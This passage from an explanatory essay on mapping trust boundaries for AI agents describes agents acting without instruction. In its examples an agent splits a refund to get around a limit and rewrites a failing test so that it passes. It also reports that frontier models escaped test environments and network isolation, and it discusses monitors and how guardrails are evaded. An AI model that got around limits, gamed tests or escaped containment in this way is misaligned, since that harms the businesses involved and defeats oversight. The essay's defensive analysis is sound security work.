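If an agent's tools or permissions change about once a month, at random times, the chance that nothing has changed *t* days after a review is *e*^(−*t*/30), which is 37% after 30 days and 5% after 90. At that rate, a company that reviews its map every 90 days would almost always have an outdated map by the next review, and changes would go unnoticed for an average of 45 days.

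Automated discovery shortens that wait, because software can compare the register with the running system every day and report new tools, keys and network connections. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) calls a network inventory "foundational" and lists continuous validation as one of its principles. The guide covers networks in general, but its advice is at least as relevant to agents, because their connections can change during a conversation.

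Discovery software can't complete the map, though. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to prepare four things before one happens:

- a catalogue of machine identities, including keys and delegation tokens
- a map of data flows
- a description of how the system fails
- a plan for what they can isolate without breaking the rest of their systems

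Software can collect much of the catalogue. It may detect that the shop's agent calls the courier, but it won't detect that customers write the delivery notes. It also can't inspect accounts it has no access to, such as personal accounts that staff use for unapproved tools. Because it needs to read so many settings, its own credentials belong near the top of the asset list.

Discovery software may also report too much. If Daniel gets an alert whenever a supplier corrects a spelling mistake in a tool's description, he will soon approve the alerts without reading them. He can reserve urgent alerts for changes in who can write content, what authority the agent uses, which assets it can reach or which controls apply.

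Blocking anything that isn't in the register is safer still. If the courier adds a tool, the agent can't call it until somebody has assessed it. An outdated register then causes a failed job, which people notice, whereas with a discovery tool, the agent can use the new connection until the next scan.

Periodic reviews are still useful for finding changes that leave no technical trace. For example, Priya may have started using the agent for billing questions, or the person named as a boundary's owner may have stopped checking it. A short conversation every three months would catch both changes.

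### Agents that cross boundaries unprompted

Most of the threats in Daniel's table begin with an outsider, but agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Many of the file losses that Zhong and colleagues collected involved no attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies, lists unauthorised decisions and user error alongside deliberate attacks in its slides on AI incidents. One could therefore object that trust boundaries are the wrong tool for agents.

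In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA call the most serious of these cases "control incidents". An agent causes one when it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set to limit the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

Suppose the shoe shop's agent gets around the refund limit by splitting one $600 refund into three. The shop loses $600 whether or not someone told the agent to do it. If a customer's hidden text told it to, the agencies would treat the split as the result of an instruction, not as a control incident, because their definition excludes prompt injection. If the agent did it unprompted to finish the job, it could be a control incident.

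The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. Their ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and some also suit companies that only use highly capable agents.

Incidents involving AI agents had already given the agencies reason to write their recommendations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed over the summer that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred, but this is a guess, and nobody has confirmed those incidents.

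Another case followed on 20 September, when a research model that OpenAI was training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It described the incident again in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that monitoring detected the access and that OpenAI resumed work after an investigation and security upgrades. Published accounts of the incident do not describe an attacker.

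OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the isolation, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee a more capable model won't escape. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. An incident in July had shown that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

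### Does a map of assets and permissions cover these cases anyway?

A defender of trust boundaries can reply that the cause of an agent's bad request often doesn't matter. The order system refuses a request for another customer's order whether the agent is following a hostile email or has made a mistake. Mapping what an agent can reach should therefore cover both cases.

This is largely right about controls on access, but Daniel's method still misses some disclosures. His disclosure paths all start from an untrusted source, and an agent that acts unprompted can disclose an asset without one. For example, an agent that reads only files written by trusted staff would have no disclosure paths by his original count, yet it could still email a confidential file to the wrong person. He should therefore also count pairs of assets and channels. Priya's agent had 4 × 2 = 8 such pairs at first and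 has 3 × 1 = 3 with the controls.

Some of Daniel's reasons for dismissing threats also fail. He dismissed every threat for shell output because an attacker would need control of the laptop to change it, but the agent itself runs commands on the laptop. It could rewrite a failing test so that it passes, and Priya might then send a dentist a fix that doesn't work. Daniel should recheck the dismissed cells, treating the agent as the attacker.

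Controls on incoming text need the same scrutiny. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch a problem that arises without them. A monitor that checks the agent's actions might, but according to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. The president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this because researchers have too much data to read.

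The most serious problem with a map of permissions is that it shows only the routes its author knows about. A diagram of OpenAI's intended design would have shown no route from the research model to the internet. The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so it makes sense to test whether routes missing from the map are actually closed.

They recommend that both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them, but that AI be used only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it went too far. Daniel's tester tried three forbidden actions from inside the sandbox. Daniel could also set up a copy of the system with made-up data, give the agent a harmless job that it can't finish without leaving the sandbox, and see what it does. If it finds a way out, he can add that new flow to the diagram.

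Companies could handle both kinds of event through one process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a workshop report that covers attacks on AI systems together with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A single process would suit a company like Priya's, which may need to revoke a key long before it knows why the agent misused it.

### What NIST's mathematical result proves

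On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, represents guardrails as a checker *C*. Given a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, the checker returns 1 only if *T* is true and it can verify *p*. The theorem is that every checker has some true statement *T* for which *C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*. The argument works like this:

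1. Take the infinite set of prompts that a policy blocks, and pick a large number *n*. For a prompt *x* in this set, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify it for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all the prompts and proofs and outputs the first prompt whose proof passes.
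4. That program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and *n* is 10,000, the program has about 1,014 bits.
5. A program of 1,014 bits has now output a prompt that supposedly requires more than 10,000. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

The theorem assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. A complete list of forbidden prompts could in principle exist for such a model, but there are too many possible prompts to test them all.

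The unprovable statement is about the length of programs. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but this goes beyond the proof, because the prompts in the proof are ones the policy already blocks. The theorem applies even to a guardrail that refuses every prompt, which no prompt can get past. An argument that evasion is inevitable therefore has to use the fact that a useful system must answer some requests, which this proof doesn't do.

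The conclusion may well be true of useful systems, and the tests of prompt injection are better evidence for it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies more directly to agents. It shows that if a rulebook approves plans only on finite evidence that a machine can check, it cannot approve every safe plan without also approving some unsafe ones. For example, no finite record of a plan's steps can show that the plan will never open a safe, because the next step might. A time limit makes the question answerable, but a checker that is always correct must use nearly all of that time on some plans.

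A company can still use a rule that rejects some safe plans. The shoe shop's payment system refuses every refund above $200, including deserved ones. This rule is easy to check and doesn't require predicting what the agent will do next. Many controls at trust boundaries work this way, so a person has to handle the exceptions.

### Does the proof support continuous monitoring?

NIST says the proof supports moving from a "one and done" security model to continuous monitoring and updating. It recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

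This is good advice, but the theorem doesn't favour monitoring over a one-time assessment. Vassilev counts monitoring among the guardrails, so the same limit applies to a monitor. Adding a rule produces another finite set of rules, so the theorem still applies. The theorem also doesn't estimate how many successful attacks remain or how long they take to find, so Daniel can't use it to choose between weekly and yearly reviews.

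The practical case that these maps go out of date is stronger. Attackers adapt, as CAISI's tailored attacks showed. A new rule can stop an attack that worked yesterday, even if it can't stop every future one. Tools and permissions also change, so an assessment from March can't cover a connection that somebody added in June.

Limiting the damage from attacks deserves as much attention as finding new ones, particularly at a small company that can't afford a permanent team of testers. Priya's company may never learn which sentence would fool its agent, but it can keep the publishing token off her laptop and practise restoring the project folder from a backup.
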